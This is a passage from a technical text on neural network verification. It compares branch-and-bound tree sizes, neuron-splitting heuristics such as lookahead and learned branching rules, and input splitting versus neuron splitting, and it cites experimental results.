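Finding a minimum is also harder than proving a property with a large margin. Gurobi has to show that no region contains a value noticeably below the best one found so far. Any region whose minimum is close to that value has a margin near zero, so the solver may have to split it until almost no relaxation error is left. These results probably apply more to hard properties than to easy ones.

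### Why 2^n is a poor forecast of running time

For image classifiers, R is usually unknown, but some studies count the cases that a verifier opens. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, recorded the trees of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that grew out of Beta-CROWN, on 100 problems for each of five networks. Three of them show how little the number of neurons predicts:

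| Network | ReLU neurons | Patterns on paper | Tree size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers of 256 | 512 | 10^154 | 163 |
| MNIST, four layers of 256 | 1,024 | 10^308 | 2,535 |
| CIFAR-10, wide convolutional | 6,244 | 10^1880 | 877 |

The CIFAR-10 network has six times as many neurons as the larger MNIST network, but its tree is only a third of the size. The neuron counts include all ReLU neurons, so the number of unstable ones, n, is smaller. Still, a tree of 2,535 cases has 1,268 leaves, and if the tree is balanced, each path fixes only about ten neurons. 2^n would match the number of leaves only if n were about ten, which is implausible for most boxes around images in a network of 1,024 neurons.

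The relevant exponent is the number of splits needed along a path, which can be estimated from the bounds. Ren and colleagues examined how the relaxed minimum changes from a case to the cases below it. Splitting can occasionally lower this minimum in α,β-CROWN, because the tool chooses a new lower line for each open neuron every time. But the minimum rose or stayed the same in 97% to nearly 100% of steps, depending on the network. It never fell along at least 97% of paths on four of the five networks, and along 72% of paths on the larger MNIST network.

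If the bound rises steadily, the first few splits give a rough estimate of how deep a path will go. Suppose the relaxed minimum is −6 at the root and −4 after three splits. At that rate it reaches zero after nine splits, and if other paths are similar, the tree has about 2^9 = 512 leaves. The estimate can be far off, since the improvement per split may shrink once the most useful neurons have been split. But unlike 2^n, it accounts for the margin and the quality of the relaxation.

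Ren and colleagues use this extrapolation to save time instead of to forecast. Their method fixes several neurons at once to jump to the depth where the bound should turn positive, and corrects the estimate if it is wrong. On the problems they tested, this reduced the average time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network. The best case took 45% less time and the worst took 17% more.

Even if the verifier predicted every depth correctly, skipping cases would save only about half the bound computations on the same tree. The proof needs a bound for every leaf, and a tree with L leaves has only L − 1 other cases to skip.

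### What a good choice of neuron can save

A good choice of the next neuron to split can shrink the tree by much more than half. In the 62-neuron network, the right first split reduced the tree from two million leaves to two. Such a split is hard to recognize in advance.

Most scoring rules estimate how much a split will improve the bound. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), the default rule in α,β-CROWN, uses a quick score to pick a few promising neurons, then tries splitting each one. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the trial to two or more splits in a row, so that a split's score also reflects how it affects later splits.

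One of their scores counts how many other neurons become stable in each of the two cases. If the split fixes a neurons in one case and b in the other, the score is

a × b / (a + b + 1).

A split that fixes five neurons on each side scores 2.3, while one that fixes nine on one side and one on the other scores 0.8, although both fix ten in total. The balanced split scores higher because the tree can grow exponentially with the number of open neurons. If m neurons are open just after the split, before a of them are fixed on one side and b on the other, the two subtrees have at most 2^(m−a) + 2^(m−b) leaves in total. That bound is 2^(m−4) for the balanced split and slightly more than 2^(m−1) for the other, about eight times as large.

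Davis and colleagues used lookahead only near the top of the tree, where a bad split duplicates the most work, and used the usual rule below that. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead made the proofs that needed branching 15% to 24% faster on average, but the number of finished proofs rose only from 411 to 413 across six networks. In Marabou, the effect depended on the benchmark. With one base rule, lookahead raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 out of 235 in a benchmark built from activation patterns, while on the three larger MNIST networks the count changed by at most six.

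Trying out splits before choosing one, called lookahead, takes time, so it saves time overall only if the tree is large. On one easy problem, lookahead increased the running time from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds. On a hard one, it took 7 seconds and reduced the total from 538 seconds to 66. Davis and colleagues report times but not case counts, and the trees probably shrank by a larger factor than the running times did.

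Ferrari and colleagues counted the cases their branching rule needed. The rule scores a neuron by how strongly the multi-neuron constraints involving it affect the current bound. On most problems, it needed one to two orders of magnitude fewer cases than BaBSR, an older rule that ignores those constraints. For the weakly regularized network, it raised the number of proved images from 47 to 51. Dividing the score by the estimated computation the split requires raised the number to 55.

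Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning, starting from examples of existing rules, to train a program to choose the splits in Marabou. On 170 problems from the collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of one hour each, it left 23 unsolved, while the three fixed rules left 25, 27 and 63. Its average time was 693 seconds, compared with 771 seconds for the best fixed rule, but it used more solver iterations than that rule.

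Two features of the setup may have kept the gain small. First, every rule in the comparison made the same first three splits, so the test doesn't compare their choices at the top of the tree. Second, the training penalty for a split is the number of further splits it leads to, divided by the theoretical maximum, 2^k − 1, where k is the number of neurons still open. This gives nearly all trees of practical size almost the same penalty. With 50 open neurons, a million further splits give a penalty of about one in a billion, barely different from the penalty for ten.

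A better splitting rule can at most find the smallest tree that the relaxation allows. In the 20-pair network with a margin of 0.25, every splitting order needs at least 1,048,576 leaves if the verifier uses the triangle relaxation, so only a tighter relaxation can bring the count below that.

The order in which the verifier examines open cases hardly matters for a true property, because it has to close every case in the end. For a false one, the search can stop at the first counterexample. Bak and colleagues compared two orders in their listing program, one that finished a whole layer before going deeper and one that followed a single path to the end first. Both took about the same time on true properties, but the second reached counterexamples sooner and solved about 120 of the 180 instances within ten minutes, compared with 90 for the first.

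### Splitting the inputs instead of the neurons

A verifier can also divide X into smaller boxes and bound f on each, which narrows the ranges of many neurons at once. If it cuts the square example at x₂ = 0, p is at most −1 in the lower half, so P is off and f is at least 0.5. In the upper half, q is at least 1, so Q is on, and the triangle for P gives a relaxed minimum of 0.5. Neither half needs further splitting, even though each contains inputs from two activation regions. Cutting at x₁ = 0 works less well because the relaxed minimum in the right half is still about −0.83.

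The number of boxes depends mainly on the number of inputs. Suppose that the bound on a box of half-width r misses the true minimum by at most K × r for some constant K. Interval arithmetic has this property, although K can be large in deep networks. With margin m, every box with r below m/K closes. A region of half-width ε then needs about

(εK/m)^d

boxes, where d is the number of inputs. Neither n nor R appears in the formula.

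With five inputs and εK/m = 8, there are 32,768 boxes, and halving the margin multiplies that number by 32. The number of boxes can be far less than 2^n for a network with 50 unstable neurons. With 784 inputs, cutting every input once gives 2^784 boxes. Ferrari and colleagues therefore call input splitting inefficient in high dimensions and split only neurons. The tools that do well on the collision-avoidance networks, however, often split the inputs.

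A verifier doesn't have to split every input, but when there are many inputs, splitting one barely narrows the pre-activation ranges. In the 64-input Hadamard layer, each pre-activation has a range of width 128, and halving the range of one input reduces this to 127. Splitting a neuron, by contrast, completely removes that neuron's relaxation error, however many inputs it has.

A cut through the input region can also follow a neuron's boundary instead of running parallel to a side of the box. For a first-layer neuron this is the same as a neuron split, but the verifier can also use the cut to narrow the inputs. After each split, Bak and colleagues' listing program shrinks the input box to fit the part that remains, then computes quick bounds on the smaller box. In the square, the case with P on requires x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 2. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ must be at least 0.25. On the smaller box, q is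 at least 2, so Q is on and needs no split.

For network 1-1 and Property 1, shrinking the box this way cut the listing time from 129 to 50 seconds on a single processor core. Using linear programs to find the smallest possible box was slower, at 65 seconds, because the extra precision did not save enough time to offset solving the extra programs. All three versions list the same patterns, since shrinking the box only speeds up the tests that decide whether a neuron needs a split.

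In a branch-and-bound search, the smaller box can also close cases earlier, as it did in the 62-neuron network. The benefit depends on how much one cut narrows the inputs. The cut removes more than half of the range of x₂ in the square, but nothing in the Hadamard layer with t = 32.

The number of unstable neurons n and the input dimension d are a rough guide to which method to try first. With five inputs and 200 unstable neurons, splitting the input or listing every pattern is reasonable. With 784 inputs and 15 unstable neurons, neuron splitting needs at most 2^15 = 32,768 leaves, even if no branch closes early. With hundreds of both, these counts don't guarantee a short proof, and the result depends on how large the margin is compared with the relaxation error.
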